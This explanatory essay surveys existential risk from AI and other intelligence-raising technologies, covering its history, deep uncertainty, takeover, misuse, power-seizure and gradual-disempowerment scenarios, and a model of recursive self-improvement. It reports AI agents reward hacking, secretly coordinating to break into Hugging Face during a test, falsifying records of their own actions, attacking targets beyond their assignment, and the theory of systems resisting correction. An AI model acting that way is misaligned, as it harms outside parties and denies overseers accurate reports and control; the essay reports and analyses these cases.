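# Existential Risks from Technologies That Raise Intelligence, and How to Respond When the Odds Are Unknown

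## What counts as an intelligence-related technology and as an existential risk

An intelligence-related technology is one that creates new problem-solving minds or makes existing ones much more capable. Artificial intelligence (AI) is the best-known example. Others include computer copies of human brains, genetic selection, drugs that sharpen thinking, and implants that connect a brain to a computer. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. For decades, some mathematicians, philosophers and computer scientists have argued that such technologies pose existential risks, while others have found the argument far-fetched. They disagree about events nobody has observed, so the debate depends heavily on exactly what these terms mean.

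Most technologies that frighten people, such as bombs and engineered viruses, do one kind of damage. Intelligence is the ability that let people make bombs and might let them make such viruses, and it underlies every other technology too. It also put humans in charge of other animals. Gorillas are far stronger than people, yet their survival now depends mostly on what people decide about forests and hunting. In the essay *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993), a mathematician and science fiction writer, attributed this advantage over animals to speed. Animals often adapt to a new problem only as fast as natural selection allows, over generations, while a person can imagine several courses of action and reject the bad ones in an afternoon. Vinge judged, without measuring, that people can therefore solve many problems thousands of times faster than natural selection does. He expected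 machines that ran such mental trials faster still to have roughly the same advantage over people that people have over animals.

The comparison is weaker evidence than it looks. It rests on a single case, and much of the human advantage came from language and from knowledge accumulated over many lifetimes. A lone human without tools or teachers is no match for a gorilla. People also wanted land that other species lived on, whereas a machine's goals depend at least partly on its makers. The case does support the narrower claim that a large gap in problem-solving ability can leave the weaker side with no control over its future, even if the stronger side bears it no ill will.

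### Where the idea came from

The idea of amplifying intelligence as engines amplify muscle goes back to the British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby. In *Design for an Intelligence Amplifier*, Ashby (1956) argued that society could not expect to find a genius equal to its problems, because surveys had found few people with an IQ above 150 and none above 200. He suggested that the Romans must sometimes have thought of breeding stronger slaves, when they needed an engine. A workman in Ashby's day controlled about a thousand horsepower, ten thousand times what his own muscles supplied. The same ratio would turn an IQ of 100 into an IQ of a million. That number is only an illustration, because an IQ score marks a person's place among other test-takers, and it is not clear what multiplying it would mean.

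Ashby's account of what intelligence does has held up better. He argued that producing possible answers is easy, but picking the right one is rare. He calculated that if someone reads the left and right turns of the molecules in a cubic centimetre of air as a code, they spell out a short trigonometric equation more than 100,000 times a second, though they spell out false equations just as readily. Ashby therefore treated intelligence as the power of appropriate selection, which can be measured in bits. Choosing between two plumbers is a selection of one bit. That choice can lead to a larger selection, as when a secretary then finds the chosen plumber's number among 50,000 in the directory, which is a selection of 15.6 bits.

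Ashby used this to answer critics who held that a machine can never do more than its designer put into it. The designer selects a goal and a mechanism, and the mechanism then searches far more possibilities than the designer looked at. This seems to be a sound argument that such a machine is possible in principle, but it doesn't show how hard the machine would be to build. Ashby himself expected that building a solver for real economic problems would be formidably difficult.

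Douglas Engelbart, an engineer at the Stanford Research Institute, used the phrase "intelligence amplification" for a more modest project. In *Augmenting Human Intellect*, a 1962 report, he attributed the amplified intelligence to a whole system made up of a person, physical tools, language, methods of work, and the training to use them. He did not plan to raise anyone's native intelligence. To see how much a tool matters, he made one worse by tying a pencil to a brick. Writing became slower, less precise and tiring for the hand. He then asked how record-keeping, government and long chains of reasoning would have developed if humanity had never had a better pen. In *A Conceptual Framework for the Augmentation of Man's Intellect*, Engelbart (1963) counted as gains both quicker answers and answers to problems the person previously could not solve.

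*Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) shifted the emphasis from helping human thinkers to overtaking them. I. J. Good, a statistician, reasoned that a machine better than people at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines. It might therefore start an intelligence explosion, in which smarter systems build still smarter ones at an ever faster pace. The paper's abstract opens with the claim that human survival depends on building such a machine early, though Good added the condition that the machine be docile enough to explain how to control it. Later writers nevertheless mostly cite the paper as a warning.

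Vinge dropped the reassurance and named the physical extinction of humanity as one possible result of superhuman intelligence, which he expected between 2005 and 2030. He also listed routes to it other than AI: networks of computers and their users, close links between people and computers, and biological improvement of the brain. He had hoped that amplifying human intelligence would be safer than building AI, but he ended up unsure. An early reader pointed out that amplification would create "a rather sinister elite", and Vinge suspected that a mind built from scratch might be gentler than one with a long evolutionary history of deadly competition.

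The astronomer Martin Rees put Vinge and the futurist Ray Kurzweil at or beyond the edge of the visionary fringe, and likened belief in a coming singularity to belief in the Rapture, according to *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden, 2023). Burden finds this scepticism reasonable for its time, because the early writers had neither a formal theory nor observations to support such large claims.

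### The five routes

The philosopher Nick Bostrom set out the now standard list in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). *Superintelligence Reading Group 3*, an online study guide to the book, gives his five routes, which in plain terms are these:

- Artificial intelligence, meaning software that solves problems itself. A language model, which is a program trained on vast amounts of text, can answer a legal question or write a working computer program.
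- Brain emulation, a computer model that reproduces the working of a particular brain in detail. Engineers would scan a preserved brain, map its cells and connections, and run the map as a program. Nobody has done this for a human brain. According to The Conversation's *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen*, it would take very advanced equipment but no deep new theory.
- Changes to human biology through genes or drugs. Parents who use in vitro fertilisation might choose among their embryos by a polygenic score, a prediction of a trait made by adding up the small effects of many genetic variants.
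- Brain-computer interfaces, devices that read signals from the brain, write signals to it, or both. With an implant of this kind, a paralysed person can move a cursor by trying to move a hand.
- Better tools and organisations, such as a search engine or a well-run laboratory.

Cognitive enhancement means raising the intelligence of human beings themselves, through genes, drugs or implants. Bostrom concluded that the many routes on the list make it more likely that someone will reach superintelligence by one of them. He defines superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains, which is a higher bar than "much more capable". His conclusion holds only to the extent that the routes do not share an obstacle, and some do. Vinge noted that three of his four routes depended largely on progress in computer hardware.

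Tools and organisations are the oldest way to raise intelligence, and the only one that has already transformed the world. Writing let people store facts outside their heads, libraries and universities pooled what thousands of people knew, and a search engine now finds a page of that knowledge in under a second. IEEE's *Intelligence Amplification*, a reference page from the engineers' professional body, limits the category to tools that leave the person as the thinker, as when software suggests a diagnosis and a doctor decides. Few authors see an existential danger in such tools by themselves, because somebody still has to read the results and decide, at human speed. The benefits also spread over decades and among many people, so rivals catch up, institutions adjust, and a society that dislikes a tool has time to restrict it. Vinge, by contrast, thought the internet, together with its users,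 might produce superhuman intelligence before anything else did. More than thirty years later, the network has not done so on its own. Once a tool acts with nobody checking its choices, it belongs under artificial intelligence.

### What makes a risk existential

Humanity has always lived with some existential risk. BBVA OpenMind's *Technological Wild Cards* contrasts natural threats, such as asteroid impacts and supervolcanoes, with human-made ones, such as nuclear weapons and engineered organisms. It suggests that the greatest risks may now come from human progress.

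In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord sorted existential catastrophes into three cases. In extinction, no human beings remain. In an unrecoverable collapse, some people survive, but civilisation falls and is never rebuilt. In lock-in, society enters a state that nobody can later undo. A world dictatorship would qualify if its surveillance were good enough to find every rebel before they found an ally, even if its population were large and some of its subjects lived comfortably.

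All three are permanent, which separates an existential catastrophe from a very large one. The Black Death killed a third or more of Europe's people within a few years in the fourteenth century, but it doesn't meet the definition because Europe recovered. Lock-in could qualify even if it killed nobody. Permanence is hard to judge, since no observer at the time could tell an unrecoverable collapse from a slow recovery. Lock-in is the most contestable of the three, because every tyranny so far has ended and the claim that some future one would not is a forecast about technology that does not yet exist.

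Authors also differ on which outcomes count as existential. Burden defines the field of AI existential safety as the prevention of harms from AI that are morally comparable to human extinction or worse, and does not require those harms to be permanent. Vinge thought extinction might not be the most frightening outcome, given how people treat the animals in their power. So two people can expect the same future and still disagree about whether it counts as an existential catastrophe.

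A risk factor makes an existential catastrophe more likely without being one itself. Ord's standard example is war between great powers. Such a war would probably leave survivors able to rebuild, but it would also push governments to build weapons they would not otherwise build. The distinction matters for the five routes because an AI system that pursued its own goals might cause a catastrophe directly, while a pill that improved concentration could only change the likelihood of one. The pill might raise the risk by helping a weapons designer finish sooner, or lower it by helping people who work on vaccines. Much of the disagreement about cognitive enhancement concerns which of these effects would be larger.

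### Known odds, uncertain odds and deep uncertainty

A probability is a number from 0, for something that cannot happen, to 1, for something that must. The expected value of a choice comes from multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding up the results. Suppose 1,000 people live below an old dam, the chance that it fails this year is 1 in 100, and a failure would kill them all. The expected number of deaths is

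$$0.01 \times 1{,}000 + 0.99 \times 0 = 10.$$

Ten is the average number of deaths across many such villages, although no single village would have exactly ten. The council can still use this average to compare options. Repairs that halve the chance of failure would save five lives on average, while a clinic would save three.

If we replace the village with the world's roughly eight billion people, a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone comes to 8,000 expected deaths, and a one-in-a-thousand chance comes to eight million, not counting the generations that would never be born. These odds are invented for illustration, but they show why tiny probabilities get so much attention in this field. They also show why the method is fragile here, because if the probability is wrong by a factor of a thousand, the expected number of deaths is too.

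The likely size of such errors depends on where the probability came from. The odds for a fair die are known to be one in six for each face, and more throws add no information about them. The odds that a new drug causes liver damage are uncertain at first, but doctors can estimate them through trials. If 3,000 patients take the drug and none suffers liver damage, a statistician can say with 95 per cent confidence that the true rate is below about one in 1,000, and a larger trial will narrow the range. No such trial is possible for an existential catastrophe, because humanity cannot repeat the arrival of superhuman intelligence thousands of times and record how often it survives.

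Deep uncertainty is a worse situation than the one with the drug. Robert Lempert and colleagues at the RAND Corporation, an American policy institute, defined it in 2003 as a situation in which the parties to a decision do not know, or cannot agree on, at least one of three things: the model that connects actions to consequences, the probabilities to put into the model, and the value of the outcomes. All three problems plausibly apply to intelligence-related technologies.

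It is uncertain which model of machine improvement is right. If Good was right that a smart machine can design a smarter one, and so on upwards, a small lead could grow very quickly, but if each improvement is harder to find than the last, it might not grow much at all. The probabilities are also uncertain. Vinge reported that experts at a 1992 workshop could not agree how far the hardware of the day fell short of a human brain. A minority put the gap within a factor of a thousand, while another minority's view of nerve cells implied that it could be as large as a factor of ten billion. We now have more data on computers, but it does not settle what a computer would need in order to be dangerous. People also disagree about the value of outcomes, even where they agree on the facts. Some would call the replacement of human beings by digital minds the end of everything worth having. Vinge thought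 such a world too different from ours for the ordinary frame of good and evil.

Some statisticians reject the category of unknown odds. They argue that anyone who has to act behaves as though some probability were true, so it is more honest to write the number down. That is a fair point about consistency, but it does not make the number reliable. Two careful people may write down numbers a thousandfold apart, with no experiment to decide between them. Some questions are also more uncertain than others. An ordinary trial can test whether a stimulant raises blood pressure, but there is no agreed model for predicting whether a population that takes stimulants becomes better or worse at avoiding its own destruction.

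## How artificial intelligence could cause an existential catastrophe

Researchers have proposed four main ways artificial intelligence could lead to human extinction or a permanent loss for humanity. People could lose control of AI systems that pursue goals of their own. People could use AI to kill on a vast scale. A small group could use it to seize power permanently. Or most of humanity could gradually lose its influence as machines take over its work. Loss of control is the hardest of these to picture because it requires a machine to have a goal that nobody gave it, though the way developers train AI systems makes this less strange than it sounds.

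### How training can produce goals nobody intended

A language model contains billions of adjustable numbers. Developers first train it to predict each next word in an enormous amount of text. After every prediction, an automatic procedure adjusts the numbers slightly to make the correct word more likely. The finished program can write fluently on almost any subject, although nobody has written down the rules it follows.

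Developers then apply reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task, such as fixing faulty software, and a grader scores the result. The grader may be a person but is often another program. Training makes the model more likely to repeat whatever earned a high score. Developers also turn models into agents, which can run commands on a computer, read the results and keep working for hours.

The grader is the weak point because it measures success only approximately. In one well-known case, a program was trained on a boat-racing game that gave points for hitting targets along the course. It learned to circle the same few targets forever and never finished the race. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, describes a more recent example in its report *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). An agent told to recreate a software package obtained the original, copied it into its answer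 and received a high reward. Engineers call this reward hacking. OpenAI found that complex cheating of this sort became more common during one training run, and that training then reinforced it.

The broader problem is misalignment, in which an AI system pursues goals that its makers did not intend. A system has a "goal" in this sense if it keeps steering towards some result when circumstances change, whether or not it has feelings. Suppose one system does its tasks as intended, while another does whatever the grader rewards. As long as honest work is the easiest way to score well, the two get the same marks, and the developer cannot tell them apart. They behave differently when cheating is an easier way to score well and the grader can't detect it.

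### Loss of control to misaligned systems

The argument starts with companies building agents that plan and act better than people in most fields. Some of these agents have goals that differ from their makers'. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more money and computers, and harder to reach once the system is switched off, so a capable system has a reason to gather resources, resist correction and behave well during testing. Eventually it holds so much power that nobody can take that power back, and it uses the land, energy and materials that people need to live. The standard example is a machine told to make as many paperclips as possible, which turns the whole world into paperclips.

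The risk of existential catastrophe depends mostly on whether an AI can turn its capabilities into power. A brilliant program does not threaten humanity's survival if its owner can unplug the computer it runs on.

The best-known measurements of capability come from METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems. METR times skilled people on tasks, mostly in software, and then finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, January 2026) put this "time horizon" at 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 (OpenAI, 2023) and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 (Anthropic, 2025). A correction in March lowered the recent values by up to a fifth, which still leaves a rise of about seventyfold. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (METR, May 2026) describes measurements above 16 hours as unreliable with the current tasks. An early version of Anthropic's Claude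 Mythos Preview had already reached that limit, so these tasks cannot measure how far the strongest models have gone beyond it.

A model with a 16-hour horizon still fails half the tasks of that length. The tasks also come with clear instructions and a definite score, unlike running a company or winning a war. These measurements are evidence that AI systems are becoming more capable, but they provide no information about the systems' goals.

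Some sceptics reject even the forecast about capability. The AI researcher Yann LeCun calls language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence, according to Alliancy's *For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence* (2026). In September 2026, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus disputed that OpenAI's newest model, GPT-6 Astra, amounts to general intelligence, as Expansión reported in *AGI has arrived* (2026). If they are right, a takeover by today's kind of AI is unlikely, because it would require competence at nearly everything. But a system that is very good at one dangerous thing, such as breaking into computers, can do serious damage long before it is that broadly competent.

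That happened in July 2026, when OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test in which an agent must exploit a flaw in a piece of software and retrieve a hidden string of characters as proof. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and some tasks were impossible. The company meant to keep the agents cut off from the internet and mostly from one another, but it ran them with fewer safeguards than its public products have. Two METR researchers and a colleague from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, later examined the records. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes about 1,200 agents, out of tens of thousands, that found a way to leave one another messages. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in five days. About 700 of these agents later took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts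 AI models and data.

METR concluded that the main purpose of the attack was to find out how the test's scorer worked. Many agents had already obtained the hidden string through a shortcut, but they assumed in their written reasoning that the scorer would also check how they had obtained it. OpenAI's scorer did not check this, so the break-in could not have improved their marks. One agent hesitated to attack a real company, then carried on when another agent posted "GO". Some others refused to join in. In roughly 7 per cent of the transcripts METR evaluated, agents had also falsified small parts of the record of their own actions.

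The incident shows that reward hacking can grow into coordinated, partly concealed harm to an outside company, with no human directing it. According to OpenAI, one of its teams noticed early signs in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security problem in July did not understand what those signs meant. The incident is much weaker evidence that AI systems will try to take over the world, because these agents pursued a test score and OpenAI could shut them down once it understood what was going on. By OpenAI's own measurement, made after the incident, the agents' tendency to break into infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when the company reran the test with the instructions and software of its public product. METR's account is also limited, because its three investigators had six days on OpenAI's premises and left much of the reading to AI agents that they call often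 unreliable.

A week after the announcement, Klonick (2026) wrote in *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out and the Hype That Followed It* that the lesson was how self-serving hype steers regulators towards the wrong fixes, not that AI had gone rogue. Klonick was writing four weeks before METR published the scale of the coordination. A Hugging Face employee who worked on the company's own inquiry told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". The employee is probably right about the motive, but the argument for loss of control does not require malice, which the paperclip machine also lacks. The case was not isolated. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* lists a May incident at RubyGems, a software distribution service, and a June breach of an Australian government health portal.

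Tests by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, provide similar evidence. The institute put an early version of GPT-6 Astra in a simulated network and switched off OpenAI's filters against hacking. In 29.2 per cent of runs, the model attacked targets outside its assignment, without being asked, by tampering with software they relied on. The older GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3 per cent, as The Next Web reported in *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026). These figures count completed attacks, so the rise may reflect greater skill more than a greater tendency to stray from the assignment. Under either explanation, the results count against the hope that more capable models will keep to their instructions without further work.

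The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the most developed sceptical case in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They accept that AI capabilities will probably keep growing, but dispute that more capable systems would therefore gain power, because organisations let a system make important decisions only after it has proved itself on less important ones. In their example, if a robot sent to fetch paperclips "as quickly as possible" tried to steal them, its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before it ran anything important. Companies can also audit and monitor their systems, install automatic cut-offs, and give each system only the access its task requires. Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk, meaning that its true probability may be zero and that research could reveal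 this. They compare it to an asteroid that astronomers gave about a 2 per cent chance of hitting Earth, until better measurements settled the question. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, published in September 2025, they added that controlling AI without aligning it "doesn't even seem particularly hard".

The July incident partly supports Narayanan and Kapoor's argument. OpenAI estimates, with hindsight, that the monitoring system it had in place by late August would have raised the alarm more than a day before the break-in. Ordinary controls do seem to help with present systems. But the argument depends on organisations being careful as well as able. In July, one of the most expert AI companies in the world did not run the monitors it already had during a test of hacking ability, and the agents gained access that nobody had granted them.

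AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply from a group of forecasters, generalises this objection. The forecasters argue that the boldest users set the pace of adoption, and that Narayanan and Kapoor looked at the most cautious. They grant that there are still no good AI tools for predicting sepsis, one of Narayanan and Kapoor's examples. But they cite a study in which 76 per cent of doctors used ChatGPT in clinical decisions, mostly, they say, without going through their institutions. The argument from early trials has a second gap, because trials weed out a system that misbehaves openly but would pass one that behaves well until the stakes change. Narayanan and Kapoor regard such deception as an engineering problem, since developers can inspect a system's internals and use other AI to catch it. They may be right, but nobody can yet test this on a system more capable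 than its inspectors.

Physical obstacles would also slow a takeover. An AI system runs on chips and electricity, and people still operate the factories and power stations that produce them. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay contrasts self-driving cars, which took over two decades to develop, with AlphaZero, a program that mastered board games in hours by playing against itself. Mistakes on the road are dangerous, so learning there is slow. AI Futures Project replies that teenagers learn to drive in a few months. On this view, the delay comes from today's AI learning inefficiently from experience, which developers could fix.

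An AI system that can't act physically might also persuade people to act for it. Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not be meaningfully better than trained humans at persuading people to act against their own interests. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., 2026), a study involving the UK AI Security Institute, found that AI was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real-money donations. This is some evidence against the prediction but doesn't refute it, because people often give to charity willingly. The obstacles to a takeover could plausibly make it take years instead of days. The extra time would help if people noticed what was happening and could agree to stop it.

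### Misuse by people

An AI system that does what its user wants can still be dangerous if the user wants mass death. An attacker could get expert help from a model, turn the advice into a working weapon, and release it. The weapon could then spread faster than anyone could respond, and humanity could die out or never recover. Experiments so far have tested whether novices can turn advice into laboratory results. But whether an attack causes an existential catastrophe depends mostly on whether a terrible death toll leads to extinction or permanent collapse. An engineered disease might be worse than any natural one, but it would still have to reach nearly every isolated community and leave too few survivors to rebuild.

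The best evidence on novices comes from *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). In the summer of 2025, the researchers gave 153 people with little laboratory experience access to a fully equipped laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions. About half, chosen at random, could use only the internet. The rest could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters off. The participants worked without human guidance on five tasks that together model making a virus from a known genetic sequence.

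The main outcome was completion of all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI completed them (5.2 per cent), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6 per cent). If AI made no difference, chance would produce a result at least this favourable to the AI group about three times in four. People with AI got further on average. More of them completed the cell-culture task, 68.8 per cent against 55.3, though that difference just missed the usual standard of statistical significance. A later analysis that pooled all the tasks estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74, which would mean that AI lowered the chance, to 2.62. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource.

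The trial by Hong and colleagues does not rule out that AI helps with biological weapons. They had planned for success rates of about 19 and 40 per cent, but so few participants succeeded that the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. It does make a very large benefit to novices from mid-2025 models unlikely. The researchers warn against using the result as a worst-case estimate, because companies have since released stronger models and people are getting better at using them. A trained biologist may also gain more from the same advice than a student who cannot tell when it is wrong. However, the work was easier in some ways than a real attack would be, because participants did not have to set up a laboratory or obtain the materials.

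The evidence that AI helps with cyberattacks is much stronger, but it is harder to see how such attacks could lead to extinction. The July agents, which were pursuing a test score, found previously unknown flaws and broke into a well-run technology company. OpenAI expects freely available models to reach comparable ability soon, and criminals or governments could then carry out similar attacks deliberately. An attack that shut down power grids and hospitals could kill a great many people, but the survivors would still know how to build power stations. Cyberattack is therefore mainly a risk factor. It could, for example, start a war between great powers or let someone steal a dangerous AI system.

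Narayanan and Kapoor don't expect developers to prevent misuse by teaching models to refuse, because a marketer and a thief can ask for the same persuasive email. Their Knight First Amendment Institute essay therefore recommends email filters, secure software and checks on people who buy biological materials as the main defences. It adds that defenders can use AI to find their own weak points before attackers do. This argument is persuasive for software, where a repair can reach millions of machines within days, but less so for disease, because a vaccine takes months to make and distribute. In the Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (May 2026), they answered a critic who thought that biological and cyber risks justified limits on what companies may release. They again preferred stronger defences, though they acknowledged that governments have been reluctant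 to invest in them.

### Seizure of power by a small group

Every ruler has needed the cooperation of many people. When hardliners tried to take over the Soviet Union in August 1991, elite troops refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within three days. AI could remove this check. A government, a company or a faction inside one could gain control of AI systems well ahead of everyone else's and use them to take power, in place of the soldiers, police officers and officials who might refuse an order. It could then use automated surveillance to stop any opposition from forming. If the surveillance never failed, the regime would be permanent, an outcome known as lock-in.

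Whether a ruler could use AI to seize power depends mostly on whether machines can replace the people whose obedience the ruler needs, which they cannot do today. No army can hold a city without soldiers, and AI systems that watch a population still need police to make the arrests. Several companies also have systems of similar strength, which makes it hard for any one group to get far enough ahead to take control. The claim that such a regime would last forever is even weaker. AI would remove some of the usual causes of collapse, though, because machines that follow fixed instructions would not change sides or stop serving the regime when the ruler dies.

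There is less direct evidence about this route than about the others. The main sceptical essay, by Narayanan and Kapoor, excludes the central case, military AI, because, they say, it involves secret capabilities and needs separate treatment. AI Futures Project points out that the US Defense Department signed contracts worth $800 million with four AI companies in 2025. The contracts show that the military is interested in AI, but not how far machines will replace soldiers.

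This danger would remain even if researchers solved misalignment, because an AI system that reliably obeys its owner would be ideal for carrying out a coup. Measures against one danger can therefore increase another. If governments restrict powerful AI to a few closely guarded companies, there are fewer places where a misaligned system could escape or a terrorist could get help, but those companies become more tempting to capture. If everyone may have the technology, no group has a monopoly, but nobody can recall a dangerous system. *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026), an essay on ways the arrival of advanced AI could go wrong, describes this choice between control and distribution as especially important. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay calls the tension inescapable and favors wide access, because its authors worry more about people with too much power than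 about machines that escape control.

### Gradual disempowerment

Humanity might also lose control gradually, without a coup, an attack or a hostile machine. Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that even incremental progress in AI could erode human influence over the economy, the state and other systems that people depend on. Those systems serve human needs partly because they rely on people as workers, customers, taxpayers and soldiers. When AI does the work more cheaply, managers who keep human staff lose business to those who don't. Each replacement may be a sensible choice for the person who makes it, but together they could leave the world with institutions that run well by their own measures and no longer respond to what people want.

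*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes one pathway in which more capable AI comes into widespread use, people lose their paid jobs, and they can no longer afford what they need to survive. The outcome depends mostly on whether people who lose their economic role also lose the political power to demand a share of the wealth, which the paper's pathway leaves implicit. If they kept that power, unemployed voters could tax the machines' owners and live comfortably.

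Oil-rich states offer a rough comparison. A government funded by oil depends less on its citizens' taxes, and many such governments have been able to ignore their citizens. But Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil, and its people kept control of the revenue. This suggests that institutions matter a great deal and that it helps to have them in place early. However, even an oil state needs people to staff its police and army, and a state with advanced AI might not.

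*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such gradual scenarios, points out that they all assume AI will keep progressing without interruption while people lose their influence. This assumption is a weakness because people who were losing their livelihoods would probably strike or vote for parties that promised to restrict AI, and a serious political crisis could cut off the investment that AI development needs. To show that such a scenario would end in existential catastrophe, its defenders have to explain why every such reaction would fail or come too late.

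Narayanan and Kapoor take the gradual harms of AI seriously, including inequality, job losses and concentrated power, but think they are unlikely to be existential. They expect the change to take decades, with human work shifting towards specifying what AI should do and checking that it has done it, much as factory workers came to supervise machines. When their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute appeared, the best available survey had found that 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, though it accounted for at most 3.5 per cent of working hours. Critics reply that use is climbing quickly. The AI Futures Project cites a survey in which 51 per cent of government employees used AI daily or several times a week. *AI Is Not Normal Technology* (2026) argues that a gradual start does not make AI continuous with earlier technologies.

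Usage figures cannot settle this, because a civil servant who consults a chatbot every day may still make every decision. A better sign of trouble would be officials who could not overrule an AI system because nobody on their staff still understood the work. Slow adoption is also less reassuring here than it is against a sudden takeover. It gives societies time to write new rules for taxes and ownership, but they would have to act while they still had the power to do so, and there may be no event as visible as the July break-in to warn them.

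## What happens when intelligence is used to produce more intelligence

People would have more time to prevent these catastrophes if AI improved slowly, but it might improve quickly because AI can do some of the work of building better AI. A program that writes good software can write the software that trains its successor, and the successor may then do the same job better.

Weaker loops of this kind are common. Engineers have long used computers to design the chips for newer computers, without losing control of the process. So the important question is how strong the loop is for AI. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) examines whether AI could reach a self-sustaining acceleration, in which progress keeps speeding up even if nobody adds researchers or computers. The paper avoids using "recursive self-improvement" as a technical term because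 some people apply it to any help that AI gives its developers, and others only to AI that improves itself with no human help.

### Good's argument

Good's argument rests on two premises: that a machine could surpass the cleverest person at every intellectual activity, and that designing machines is one of those activities. He thought an intelligence explosion would then "unquestionably" follow. Cunningham and colleagues reply that it might not, if ideas become harder to find or if each round of improvement has to wait for something that intelligence can't supply.

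Suppose the first machine designs one that is 10 per cent better, which designs one that is 5 per cent better, and so on, with each gain half the size of the last. The machines never stop improving, but none is more than about 21 per cent better than the first. Good's conclusion also requires that the gains don't shrink too quickly.

He also compared the machine with a single person, but today's leading models come from companies that employ thousands. A machine could surpass the best individual designer and still make slower progress than such a company. Running many copies of it would make up the difference if there were enough computers.

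### A simple model of the loop

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky later reframed the argument as a question about the returns on reinvested intelligence. We can express them as a single number, r. Suppose AI running on a fixed stock of computers does all the research, and "capability" means how much research it does in a month. Then r is the number of times capability doubles each time the total research effort to date doubles.

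One doubling of capability requires total effort to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r). The next doubling therefore takes 2^(1/r) times as much work as the last, but the AI now works twice as fast. Dividing one by the other gives

$$\frac{\text{time for the next doubling}}{\text{time for the last doubling}} = \frac{2^{1/r}}{2} = 2^{1/r-1}.$$

When r = 0.5, total effort has to quadruple for each doubling of capability. If the effort so far is 1 unit, the first doubling takes 3 more units (from 1 to 4) and the second takes 12 (from 4 to 16). The second doubling requires four times the work and proceeds at twice the speed, so it takes twice as long as the first.

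The table shows three cases in which the first doubling takes four months. The four months and the values of r are invented for illustration.

| r | Successive doublings, in months | Time for ten doublings (about a thousandfold gain) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4, 2.8, 2, 1.4 … | about 13 months |
| 1 | 4, 4, 4, 4 … | 40 months |
| 0.5 | 4, 8, 16, 32 … | 341 years |

At r = 2, each doubling takes about 0.71 times as long as the one before, so even an endless series of doublings would take less than 14 months in total. No real machine can double endlessly, so growth would hit some limit that the model leaves out. For example, if a program already uses half of what a chip can do, better programming can at most double its speed.

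Growth is an explosion in the mathematical sense only if r is above 1, but this threshold matters less in the short run than it appears to from the table. Ten doublings would take about 31 months at r = 1.1 and about 58 months at r = 0.9, so either value would transform the technology within five years. The value of r might also start above 1 and fall once researchers have found the easy improvements, which would produce a spurt of growth that then fades.

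### What could weaken the loop

The most obvious obstacle is computing power. AI companies test ideas mostly by training experimental models, and Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that experiments took about 90 per cent of OpenAI's research computing in 2024. A million automated researchers sharing the same computers would spend much of their time waiting for results. They might partly compensate by choosing better experiments or running smaller ones. Economists' estimates of how far extra researchers can substitute for extra computers have been inconclusive.

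Small experiments may not be enough, however. Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that better training methods have helped large models more than small ones. If so, automated researchers might invent methods that help only on hardware that doesn't exist yet. Alternatively, developers may have found methods suited to large models because they were building large models, and may have found others if they had been short of chips. These explanations are hard to separate using the historical record, because companies were adding computers the whole time.

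Some tasks may still need people. If AI did nine tenths of a project instantly and people did the remaining tenth at their usual speed, the project would go only ten times faster. Engineers call this limit Amdahl's law. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that Anthropic has already run into it. As Claude writes more of the company's code, the human engineers who check that code have become the constraint. Narayanan expects this to last. He thinks AI will take over any work that people can specify as a task, and that people will keep the work between those tasks, which is hard to specify but still essential.

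The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel takes the opposite view. Noahpinion, in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, quotes his argument that AI research is much like mathematics, where AI went from unreliable addition to a claimed solution of a Millennium Prize problem in about three years. He argues that in both fields, persistence turns up many improvements that people missed. The comparison works well for the parts of AI research where a computer can score the answer within minutes, but less well for deciding which large and expensive training run to attempt.

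Ideas may also get harder to find. In industries from farming to semiconductors, steady progress has required an ever larger research effort. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare an AI agent to a robot that helps with the apple harvest. The worry is that the agent will quickly find the easy ideas, as the robot clears the low branches, and leave the hard ones to people.

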